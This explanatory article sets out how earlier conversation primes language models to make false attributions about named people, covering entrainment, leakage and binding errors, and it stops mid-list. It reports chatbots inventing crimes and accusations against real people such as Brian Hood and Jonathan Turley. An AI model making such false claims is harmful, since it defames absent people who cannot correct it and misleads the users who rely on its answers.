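# How earlier conversation leads AI models to make false claims about named people and organisations

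## How a chatbot comes to say something false about a real person

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models, and people use them to look up other people. Sometimes the answer contains a *false attribution*, a false statement about what a *named entity* (a particular person or organisation referred to by name) did, said or is.

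In an early case, a user asked ChatGPT what role Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had played in the Securency bribery scandal. ChatGPT answered that Hood had faced three counts of conspiracy to bribe foreign officials and one of false accounting, had pleaded guilty in 2012 and had been sentenced to two years and three months in prison. The account was false, as *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) recounts, and Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023. Wang and Musser, in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, describe a court reporter who covered child abuse cases and was himself accused of child molestation, and a professor whom a search tool confused with a convicted terrorist with a similar name. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT also invented harassment accusations against several law professors,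 including Jonathan Turley, when Eugene Volokh, himself a law professor, questioned it.

When a chatbot says something false about a real person, researchers call it hallucination, a word that covers several different failures. In one of them, text that comes before the question in the conversation makes a false accusation more likely.

### How a model picks its next word

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("embezzling" may take two or three). Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities by dividing e raised to each token's logit by the sum of e raised to every token's logit. If one logit rises by d while the others stay the same, the odds of that token grow by a factor of e^d. A rise of 2.3 makes an unlikely token about ten times likelier, and a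 rise of 4.6 about a hundred times.

The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Another setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens before the draw. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. The output was 3 July, then 15 June, then 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

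Each token the model draws becomes part of the text that shapes the next. After writing "convicted", the model is likely to add a crime, a year and a sentence, which is probably why the answer about Hood was so detailed.

The model computes the logits through a stack of layers. At every layer it keeps a list of numbers for each token's position, and two kinds of component add to that list. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier positions to later ones by adding a weighted mixture of the information at the earlier positions. Feed-forward components work on one position at a time and add associations that the model stored in training, so the position of "Germany" comes to hold information about Germany. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) traced both kinds of component in small open models and found that feed-forward components also add associations for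 words irrelevant to the question. When "Computers are useful" came before a question about Germany's capital, associations with computers built up alongside those with Germany, and some heads carried the irrelevant material to the last position, where the model computes its prediction.

### Two sources for one answer

A chatbot's answer about a person draws on two sources. The first is *parametric memory*, the information stored in the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The second is the prompt, which consists of the question, the earlier conversation, and any documents or search results the software adds.

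A model's parameters store a lot of information about famous people. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives the example of Richard Nixon, whose misdeeds a model can describe accurately and confidently. When a name seldom appears in the training text, the model makes a statistical best guess. ChatGPT 3.5, but not 4.0, produced the false claim that Lemley himself had been liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, and the paper suggests that this association may have been enough to produce the claim.

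Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out and must have memorised them to answer reliably. Kalai and colleagues show that after the first phase of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth wrong, even if every training document is true. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for those scores reward guessing.

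A model's weights hold little information about a private person's career or birthday, so the prompt has more influence on what the model says about either.

### What a prime is

Dana Reyes is an invented example of a person whom the training text hardly mentions. A user spends ten minutes discussing with a chatbot how notorious embezzlers moved money and how auditors caught them, then types "What is Dana Reyes known for?" If the earlier discussion, which never mentioned Reyes, makes the chatbot more likely to answer that she embezzled money, it has acted as a *prime*, meaning earlier text that shifts an answer without giving evidence about the entity asked about.

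"More likely" here means more likely than with a *control prompt*, which is the same request with the prime removed or replaced by neutral text. For example, the control could be the question about Reyes alone, or the same question after ten minutes of conversation about baking bread. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) used both forms in *Guilt by Association*. In one experiment, "Henry likes koalas" came before "Michael's favorite food is", and the control kept only the second sentence. In another, the control replaced "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" with "Someone was walking down the street". Replacement changes the shape of the prompt less than removal does, though Chen and colleagues concede that their generic phrases were not a perfect match.

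The comparison comes down to a subtraction, which Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, apply to whole sentences. For Reyes it would read:

log P(answer | embezzler chat, question) − log P(answer | question)

A positive result means the chat made the answer more likely. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Liu and Chu divide that sum by the number of tokens.

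The question about Hood mentioned him alongside a bribery scandal, which may have contributed to the false answer. But one false answer, without a control, is weak evidence of priming. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask the same version of ChatGPT a neutral question about him many times.

### Four things that resemble priming

Kukreja and colleagues sort earlier text into five classes by how it bears on the question. Their running example is "The capital of Germany is", and they report how much each class of text changed the logit of "Berlin". The right-hand column below adds a matching example for Reyes.

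| Class | Earlier text | Change in logit of "Berlin" | Counterpart for Dana Reyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 | An accurate account of her career |
| Counterfactual | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 | A false claim that she embezzled |
| Related | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 | A statement that someone else embezzled |
| Irrelevant | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 | A remark about computers |
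| Random | "Calculator." | −0.2 | A stray word |

Related, irrelevant and random text can all act as primes, since none of it is evidence about the entity in question. The related sentence even helps the model answer the question about Germany, presumably because it shows what kind of answer is expected and the model has the right one in memory. The model has little about Reyes in memory, so after a run of people linked to financial crimes, it may simply attribute one to Reyes too. This last point is an inference, because Kukreja and colleagues worked with base models, which have had no training as chatbots, and did not test conversations of several turns.

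A chatbot's answer should change when the earlier conversation contains legitimate evidence, such as a genuine court record of Reyes's conviction, or settles which of several people called Dana Reyes the user means. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a mild example of helpful context in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Given "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model continued with words like "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russian in Russia came first, the top continuations shifted to Spanish. A model can still attach evidence to the wrong person, as the search tool did when it summarised search results and merged the professor with the terrorist.

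It is also not priming when a user asks for a short story in which Reyes robs her employer, because the user asked for the accusation. The distinction is not always clear, however. The test scenarios in *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for content filters, include a realistic-sounding press release about a politician's scandal, written as comedy, and a roast that blurs jokes with factual claims. Someone who reads either text outside the chat may not know it was a joke.

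A user can also state the falsehood in the prompt, as in "Dana Reyes stole from her firm. What is she known for?" A model that repeats the claim has relied on the user's false statement. This case is in the counterfactual row of the table. The embezzler chat is stranger, because it contains no claim about Reyes for the model to accept or reject.

The last error that can look like an effect of earlier conversation is a false claim learned in training, such as an old rumour on a web page. The control prompt tests for this by asking the same question without the earlier conversation. If the accusation appears about as often, the embezzler chat did not cause it. Both causes can also act together, when the model learned a weak association in training and the earlier conversation makes it more likely to come up.

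### Why a small rise in probability matters

Suppose that a model given only the question accuses Reyes in 1 of every 10,000 answers, and that the embezzler chat multiplies the odds of an accusation by about 20, as a logit increase of 3 would. The chance becomes about 1 in 500. These figures are invented, but a jump of that size is plausible for a single word. Niu and colleagues tested five models of up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and found that words with a starting probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could become 10 to 100 times more likely once they had appeared in the prompt.

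One user would hardly notice the difference, but it becomes clear over many users. If p is the chance that a single answer contains the accusation, the chance that at least one of n answers does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a thousand questions, that is about 10% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher. In practice, p varies with the wording of the question, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, multiply the separate values of (1 − p) together and subtract the product from 1. They note that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which would include a strongly primed question.

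Few people ask about any particular private person, but the total number of such questions is large. Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026. If one in a thousand of them asked about one obscure person each week, the lower rate would produce 120 false accusations a week. If a prime preceded every question, the higher rate would produce 2,400.

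Small tests miss events this rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the software always chose the most likely token, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. With 10,000 random draws for each request, 74% got at least one. Ordinary rewording could also shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The requests were for help with wrongdoing, such as writing a deceptive email, so the figures do not transfer to questions about people, but there too, more draws make a rare answer more likely to appear at least once. If a service uses a top-p cut-off, a very unlikely token may never come up, and a rise in its probability matters only if it brings the token within the cut-off.

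### Why an accusation is not an ordinary error

A false accusation is harder to correct than a wrong capital city, which the user can look up in an atlas. The accused person is absent from the conversation and will probably never learn of it, so nobody present has both the knowledge and the motive to object. False accusations are also hard to spot. Henderson and colleagues point out that invented reports of crimes look like real ones, with made-up quotations from reputable newspapers, and that readers who have seen a chatbot get many facts right have some reason to believe the next one. Even if the model is accurate on average, a single false answer to an employer or a landlord may harm the accused person, and may also give them grounds to sue for defamation if the legal elements are present.

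Most experiments on priming use harmless traits. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) studied traits such as favourite colours in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, and Chen and colleagues used favourite animals. The results may carry over to accusations, since even random words become more likely once they have appeared in a prompt. But they may not, since developers train chatbots to be careful with damaging claims about people, and a question about someone's favourite food doesn't require that caution.

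*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models with a Swiss focus, describes a more direct test. Before release, testers asked the models about private people and used a two-stage prompt about an invented lawsuit. The models refused the great majority of requests for information about private people, and they almost always rejected the invented lawsuit in English, German, French and Italian. The exception was Serbian, which the testers had included because it had comparatively little training text.

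## How words already in the conversation become more likely in the answer

A ten-minute conversation about embezzlers leaves words such as "embezzling", "fraud" and "convicted" in the prompt, probably many times over. When the user then asks about Dana Reyes, those words have a head start. Niu and colleagues call the effect *contextual entrainment*: a token becomes more likely because it has already appeared in the prompt, even if it has nothing to do with the question. For a single token t, they measure it as the rise in the token's logit:

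logit(t | earlier text, question) − logit(t | question)

### From the prompt to the answer

Suppose the conversation contains "embezzling" (treated as a single token for simplicity) and the model has begun its answer with "Dana Reyes is known for". The model can come to repeat "embezzling" in its answer through four steps.

1. The list of numbers at the position of "embezzling" comes to represent the word and its associations, perhaps with money or prison.
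2. At the last position, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions so far. Some heads give a share to "embezzling".
3. Each head transforms the information at every position, multiplies it by that position's weight and adds the result to the list of numbers at the last position.
4. Every token in the vocabulary has a fixed list of numbers of its own. The model multiplies that list, entry by entry, with the list at the last position, and the sum of the products is the token's logit. If a head has added numbers that resemble those for "embezzling", the logit of "embezzling" rises.

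In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues checked the third step by replacing the information that a head read at one position with the information for a different word, while holding the attention weights fixed. In all five models they tested, the output of the copying heads moved towards the replacement word, so these heads pass on the identity of the word they read. Some heads also blend several earlier words into one output. After a long conversation about embezzlement, such a blend would presumably favour the vocabulary of financial crime in general.

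Niu and colleagues searched the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for those that make words already in the prompt more likely in the answer. They gave each head an on/off switch and trained the switches to widen the gap between the right answer's logit and that of the word in a distracting sentence, while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 *entrainment heads*. Adding a distracting sentence moved the city it mentioned from an average rank of about 1,757 in the vocabulary to about 38. With the 36 heads off, the city's average rank after the same sentence was about 1,290.

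Other kinds of question involved different sets of between 30 and 110 heads. Liu and Chu later found that some heads recur across kinds of question. In each of six models, 2% to 4% of the heads accounted for roughly half of the effect on whole sentences. Niu and colleagues tested 15 kinds of fact, none of which was an accusation, so nobody has shown which heads would make a word like "embezzling" more likely.

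### Copying with and without a cue

Models can also copy by *induction*, which needs a repeated cue. If the prompt contains A followed by B, and A appears again, B becomes more likely. This works even for gibberish. After "Category 40 ids node struction", a second "Category 40 ids node" leads a model to predict "struction".

If a user had written "Dana Reyes embezzled" earlier, the model would be more likely to write "embezzled" after the next "Dana Reyes". Her name cannot have this effect in the embezzler chat because it never appears there.

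Kukreja and colleagues tested how much copying remains without a cue. They took prompts of the form A B … A and changed the first A to C, which removed the cue but left B in place. The copying heads kept 7% to 26% of their contribution to B, while heads selected for induction kept almost none (between −1% and 4%). Most of the copying therefore depended on the cue, but some did not, and a single head can copy both with and without it.

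In ordinary conversation, words other than names often make a model more likely to repeat what came earlier. If earlier sentences contain "was convicted of fraud" and the model writes "was convicted of" in its answer, "fraud" becomes more likely as the next word, whoever the subject is.

### How large the rise is

Niu and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, two Llama-2 models, and Llama-3.1-8B in both its base version and its instruction-tuned version, which has had further training to follow users' requests. A typical question was "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". One of four kinds of text came before it:

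- related: "On the inside, bananas are white."
- irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- random: "Promotion"
- counterfactual: "On the inside, bananas are green."

The researchers then measured whether "white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green" became more likely as the next word. The table gives averages for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Earlier text | Base: rise in logit | Base: probability | Instruction-tuned: rise in logit | Instruction-tuned: probability |
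|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 4.08 | 0.48% → 3% | 3.43 | 0.51% → 2% |
| Irrelevant | 4.92 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 4.58 | 0.001% → 0.07% |
| Random | 4.01 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 4.33 | 0.004% → 0.36% |

The related word's probability rises by the smallest factor, but it ends up the most likely of the three because a colour already fits a question about colour. Earlier text has the same effect on questions about organisations. When the base model had to name the city where a company has its headquarters, an earlier sentence about a different company raised the probability of that other company's city from 0.15% to about 6%.

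Counterfactual text had a stronger effect than true text. The false sentence about bananas raised "green" by more than the true one raised "white". Here "counterfactual" means a false statement about a different entity from the one in the question, whereas Kukreja and colleagues use it for a false statement about the same entity. The result suggests that a false story about one person could prompt a false claim about another more strongly than a true story would, but the experiment did not involve accusations.

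In one example, the prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. The model still ranked Abuja first, but Berlin came second and Moscow fourth. The word "Berlin" was not in the prompt, so the meaning of earlier text must influence the ranking in addition to any copying of its words. Researchers call this influence of meaning semantic leakage.

If the probability of an accusing word rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, its odds rise from 1/9,999 to 1/99, a factor of 101. With the other logits unchanged, this takes a logit rise of about 4.6, which is about the size of the rises in the table. In 1,000 answers, the word would appear at that point about 10 times, whereas before it would probably not have appeared at all.

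If the word consists of several tokens, the first matters most. Once the model has written "embezz", the ending is close to certain.

The averages in the table do not follow this arithmetic exactly. A logit rise of 4.92 should multiply the odds by 137, but the average probability rose only about 30-fold. This is because the earlier text also shifts other logits, and because a few questions with high probabilities dominate the average.

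### Whole sentences

Liu and Chu extended the measurement from single tokens to sentences, in 26 open models from seven families. For a sentence c of n tokens that comes before a question q, they compute

E = (1/n) × Σ [ log P(cᵢ | c, q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) − log P(cᵢ | q, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁) ]

where cᵢ is the i-th token and the sum runs over all n of them. This is the same subtraction as in the Reyes example, with the earlier sentence itself as the answer, so E is the average gain per token when the model repeats that sentence.

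One prompt put "Paris is part of France." before "Which country is Tokyo in?" Across six models and 16 kinds of fact, the average gain for a token already in the prompt was 2.02 on a natural-log scale, which makes the token about 7.5 times more likely. For a six-token sentence, the combined increase is about 180,000 times. Word-for-word repetition can still be rare because the sentence's starting probability is so small.

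The formula mixes entrainment with induction. As soon as the answer repeats "Paris is part", those words are a cue for "of France".

The earlier sentence also changed the answers models gave. On average, the six models answered 74% of questions correctly when the question stood alone, 56% after a true statement about something else, and 47% after a false statement about the entity in question. Instruction tuning reduced the drop. After a true but unhelpful statement, accuracy fell from 79% to 45% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79% to 73% for the instruction-tuned version. Results from base models may therefore overstate how much an earlier statement would affect a chatbot's answers.

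### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Earlier text can also lower the logit of the right answer, as "Computers are useful" did with "Berlin". In *The Intrusion Pathway*, the longer sentence "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3, which cuts its odds to about a tenth of what they were. This effect is separate from competition, in which "Berlin" loses probability because another word's logit rises, even if its own stays the same.

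The effect was less consistent when averaged over many questions. A short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.38 in GPT-2 XL, but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. An irrelevant paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered that logit in all five models, by 0.5 to 1.9.

The model keeps its information about Germany. Kukreja and colleagues found that the associations at the position of "Germany" were as strong as before. They traced part of the drop in the right answer's logit to particular attention heads at the last position. They scored each head by multiplying the attention it gave to the irrelevant text by the drop in its direct contribution to that logit, then averaging over many examples. The heads with the highest scores are the *intrusion heads*.

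The researchers then split the output of these heads into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the rest, which came largely from the question. The part from the irrelevant text produced between a third and nine tenths of the heads' added support for words like "computers", but it hardly affected "Berlin". "Berlin" lost support because the rest of the output contributed less to it than before.

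The harm to the right answer levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, but copying kept increasing as more text was added. The longest text tested was 300 tokens, much less than ten minutes of conversation.

Intrusion heads and entrainment heads appear to be different components. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. This is weak evidence, because 20 heads chosen at random would include none of the 36 about half the time. Their locations are stronger evidence, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the model's layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

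If a model has a faint but correct memory of Reyes as an architect, the embezzler chat might make "architect" less likely and "embezzling" more likely. This is an extrapolation from the case of computers and capital cities, which are unrelated. A conversation about notorious people is somewhat related to a question about what someone is known for, and related text often makes the right answer more likely.

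### What entrainment explains about false accusations

Entrainment explains why an accusing word becomes more likely, but not why the model applies it to a particular name. The embezzler chat would make "embezzling" more likely in an answer about Reyes, her neighbour or anyone else. If a chatbot accuses Reyes much more often than it accuses her neighbour after the same conversation, the difference must have another source, such as what the model learned about each name in training.

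Even when earlier conversation makes a word like "embezzling" more likely, the model may use it in a denial, such as "I have no record of her embezzling anything." The experiments on entrainment mostly scored one next word or one fixed sentence, so they give no direct evidence on whether a model would go on to make the accusation or deny it.

The wording of the question probably matters too. "Known for" leaves room for "embezzling", and "was born in" does not.

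### Whether larger models are less affected

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in two families of open base models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The table shows how much the earlier text raised the logit of the copied word in the smallest and the largest model of each family. "Counterfactual" here means a false statement about the entity in the question.

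| Earlier text | Cerebras-GPT, 111 million → 13 billion parameters | Pythia, 410 million → 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 → 2.30 | 4.85 → 2.06 |
| Related | 7.06 → 3.90 | 4.78 → 3.69 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 → 4.61 | 2.09 → 2.72 |
| Random | 0.82 → 1.97 | 1.68 → 2.78 |

Larger models copied less from text relevant to the question and more from irrelevant text. The changes roughly follow a power law, a × N^b, where N is the number of parameters. In Cerebras-GPT, b is −0.33 for counterfactual text and +0.22 for random words, so each doubling in size cuts the effect of counterfactual text by about 20% and increases that of random words by about 16%. According to the paper, this is because larger models become better both at copying patterns and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have stored, and a random word makes no claim to filter out.

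A statement that someone else embezzled is closest to the related class. Even in the largest Cerebras-GPT model, a rise of 3.90 multiplies the odds of the copied word by about 50. In that model, the related sentence also raised the right answer by 3.34, which nearly cancelled the copied word's gain. When a model has no right answer about a person in memory, no such rise can offset that gain.

Liu and Chu, whose largest model had 72 billion parameters, also found that entrainment falls slightly with size. In the Qwen3 family, the gain per token for a repeated opinion statement fell from 3.91 in the smallest model to 3.35 in the largest. But the effect of false statements about the entity in question grew slightly with size. That conflicts with *Better and Worse with Scale*, perhaps because one study scored whole sentences and the other single words.

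Liu and Chu also measured how the earlier text affected responses that were not in the prompt, and found that the effect grew with model size. For one set of opinion statements, the gain per token rose from 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. They suggest that larger models pick up the topic or style of the earlier text and favour whatever resembles it. A false claim about Reyes would be a response of this kind, because the embezzler chat contains no sentence about her. Larger models might therefore be less likely to repeat the chat but more likely to write something new that resembles it, though no one has tested this with accusations.

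### Chatbots and the newest models

Most people use instruction-tuned models, and the evidence on those is mixed. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) tested 15 open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on sentences with a missing last word, such as "James had to see his doctor about his". The intended word, here "rash", was possible but unlikely, and it had completed other sentences earlier in the prompt. By its last appearance, the word had become 8 to 62 times more likely in base models, but only about 2 to 6 times more likely in instruction-tuned ones.

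In the instruction-tuned models, but not in the base models, the effect also faded as more unrelated sentences came in between. An accusing word from the start of a long conversation may therefore influence a chatbot less than one in the latest message. But Niu and colleagues found similar rises in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B when the earlier text came directly before the question.

There is no known measurement of entrainment in the leading chatbots of late 2026. Tracing individual attention heads requires access to a model's weights, which the companies behind those chatbots keep private. Researchers who test closed models count correct answers instead.

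Of these studies, *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (Havaldar and Santus, 2026) is the closest to questions about real people. The researchers asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, multiple-choice questions about roughly 2,100 public companies. Some prompts began with a summary of a different company, such as Johnson & Johnson before a question about Apple. This reduced accuracy slightly but systematically, and less so in larger models. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers put the name of the company being asked about into the other company's summary, which turned the irrelevant text into false evidence.

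Irrelevant conversation may harm a model's performance more than irrelevant documents do. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) is a benchmark of reasoning, document search and tool use. Adding random documents to its tasks lowered the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash by 7.6%, while adding random chat history lowered it by 19.3%.

Other tests found less harm from earlier text. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put one or two wrong solutions to a problem in the prompt, then asked for a new one. Across four sets of problems, the effect on Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy ranged from a gain of 1 percentage point to a loss of 4. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models tested still solved short logic puzzles reliably with 32 irrelevant rules in the prompt, and size alone did not determine how well a model coped.

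Entrainment can still occur when accuracy falls only slightly. If a false accusation rose from 1 in 10,000 answers to 1 in 100, accuracy would fall by only about one percentage point.

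## How a trait mentioned for one person passes to another

After ten minutes of conversation about embezzlers, a chatbot might write that Dana Reyes falsified invoices, even if nobody had mentioned invoices. This would be *semantic leakage*, Gonen and colleagues' 2024 term for cases where the meaning of earlier text influences what a model writes, because the prompt contained no such word to copy. For false accusations, the important question is whether the leakage affects only the person the earlier text described or spreads to other people too.

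### How researchers score leakage

When Gonen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the words "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", the model continued with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat but people don't. Even a word in a figure of speech can affect what a model writes next. After a sentence in which a woman gave a project "the green light", GPT-3.5 wrote about an invitation in a bright green envelope.

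To measure leakage, the researchers compare two answers with the *concept*, here "koalas". The test answer comes from the full prompt, and the control answer comes from "His favorite food is" alone. A separate, smaller language model turns each text into a list of numbers and computes how similar the lists are. Each pair of answers then gets a score:

- 1 if the test answer is more similar to the concept than the control answer is
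- 0 if it is less similar
- ½ if the two are equally similar

The *Leak-Rate* is the average score as a percentage. Suppose the test answer is "eucalyptus leaves", with a similarity to "koalas" of 0.46, and the control answer is "pizza", with 0.12 (both figures are invented). The pair scores 1. On a second draw, the test answer is "sushi", at 0.10, and the control answer is still "pizza", so the pair scores 0. On a third, both answers are "pizza", which scores ½. The Leak-Rate over the three draws is 50%, the same as a model with no leakage would get.

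The Leak-Rate is not the share of answers that leak. If a share s of pairs leak and always score 1, while the rest split evenly, the Leak-Rate is s + (1 − s)/2, so a Leak-Rate of 75% would mean that about half the pairs leak. The Leak-Rate also doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a faint resemblance counts as much as an obvious one.

Gonen and colleagues ran 109 prompts, on topics such as colours, animals, jobs and songs, on 13 GPT and Llama models. Every model leaked, with Leak-Rates from 61% to 86% depending on the model and the similarity measure. Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also judged which answer was closer to the concept. For the instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B, their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 67%, compared with 71% to 77% from the automatic measures. In the Llama models, leakage was highest at temperature zero, so the leaked answer was often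 the model's most likely answer.

### Koalas and two different people

One explanation is that the model builds a profile of each person and infers other traits from it. For example, someone who likes yellow might conceivably enjoy driving a yellow bus. If this explanation is right, a trait should affect only answers about the person who has it, and a conversation about embezzlers should not affect answers about Reyes.

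Chen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 246 concepts, each in three versions:

- "He likes koalas. His favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is"
- "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is"

They ran all 738 prompts on nine models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered every prompt ten times at each of three temperatures. In the third version, every model's Leak-Rate stayed well above 50%, and four of the nine leaked more when the names differed than when they matched.

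Chen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a concept is enough and that the model need not build a profile of anyone. The experiment supports the first claim well, but it does not show that a trait affects Michael as strongly as Henry, because the Leak-Rate measures how often an answer moves towards the concept, not how far.

### A shop that someone walked past

The same researchers then tested a social stereotype instead of koalas. They collected 124 things that people associate with women or men, such as nail salons and hardware stores, and wrote two kinds of sentence about each. In the *direct* condition, a person engages with the thing ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"). In the *indirect* condition, the person is only near it ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). The model had to give the person's likely gender.

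In the indirect condition, where the person only walked past a thing, things associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all 124 things and all nine models, the indirect sentences shifted answers 73% as much as the direct ones.

For the four base models, Chen and colleagues also measured the next-word probabilities just after the sentence. They added up the probabilities of female words such as "She", written P(F), and of male words such as "He", written P(M), and computed the *log-odds shift*:

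log [P(F) / P(M)] after the sentence − log [P(F) / P(M)] after the control

They reversed the sign for things associated with men, so a positive number always means a shift towards the stereotype. The average shift was 0.81 for direct sentences and 0.66 for indirect ones, so the indirect shift was 81% as large. Since e^0.66 is about 1.9, the indirect sentence nearly doubled the odds of the stereotyped gender. For example, if "He" had been twice as likely as "She", a cosmetics store in the background would have made them about equally likely.

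The controls were imperfect. Neutral places such as coffee shops also moved the models slightly towards female words, by 0.11 to 0.23 in the indirect condition. This bias can't account for the result, because it cancels out in the average over both genders and 119 of the 124 indirect shifts went in the stereotyped direction.

### A chance meeting with a celebrity

These experiments used mostly small models and sentence fragments. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna) on a task closer to a real decision. Each model read a short note about an invented job applicant and rated the applicant's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on the note. Some notes gave an occupation, age, location and income, and others mentioned only hobbies. In one version, the note added that the applicant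 had "once met" one of 995 public figures "briefly at an airport".

| Effect of the airport meeting | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership rating, hobbies only | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Leadership rating, detailed note | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| Estimated income (0 to 3), detailed note | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.14 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings changed reliably. Wang and Song confirmed the two increases on a set of figures they had kept aside for that purpose, but did not re-test the drop of 0.25. The rating rose for one kind of note and fell for the other, so the celebrity's prestige did not simply transfer to the applicant.

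Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave virtually every applicant a 5, so any influence on its ratings would have been hard to detect. Gemini 3.8 Flash's null result for the airport meeting is more informative, because the model did raise its rating by 0.28 when an applicant with a sparse note had the same name as a celebrity.

Wang and Song chose public figures who were popular on Wikipedia, mostly actors, athletes, musicians and politicians. A note that an applicant had once met a notorious fraudster might lower the rating, but Wang and Song did not test notoriety separately. A lower rating would be an unfair judgement, but not yet a false statement.

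### A customer's pronoun and a mechanic's gender

Some sentences that carry no stereotype still change what a model writes about someone else. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to fill a blank with a male or female pronoun: "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." In some prompts, an earlier sentence said that the mechanic had called about "her car" or "his car", meaning the customer's, so the pronoun was no evidence of the mechanic's gender.

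All five models tended to give the mechanic the same gender as the customer, most clearly when the customer was a woman. Without the earlier sentence about the customer, four of the five followed common stereotypes about occupations and roles to some degree. When that sentence was included, the stereotyping mostly disappeared, and the customer's pronoun predicted the models' answers better than the stereotype did.

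Repetition of a recent pronoun could explain much of this. Kumar and colleagues therefore used a statistical test that allows for how far each context shifts each answer on its own, as a uniform habit of repeating would, and then checks whether any dependence remains. They found remaining dependence in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model. This share can depend heavily on the order of the pronouns in the prompt. In OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B, it was more than a quarter when the prompt listed the male pronoun first, but only 3% when it listed the female one first.

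The models also had to choose one of the two pronouns, whereas a chatbot can decline to guess. But the results suggest that models sometimes mix up the people in a text. This can also happen when the text is explicit about who did what.

### When a fact about one person becomes a claim about another

Suppose a user pastes in notes that read "Cole stole from the firm. Reyes audited the accounts", and the chatbot writes in its summary that Reyes stole from the firm. The model has attached the accusation to the wrong person. Researchers call the link between a person and an attribute a *binding*, so this is a binding error. It differs from leakage, in which the earlier text only sets a theme. A claim about Reyes that repeats the dates and sums from Cole's theft suggests a binding error, while newly invented crimes suggest leakage.

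Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters keep track of bindings. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and the question "Who loves pie?", a model can find Ann in three ways:

- The *positional* mechanism works out that pie is in the second clause, then retrieves the person in that clause.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question to look up its partner directly.
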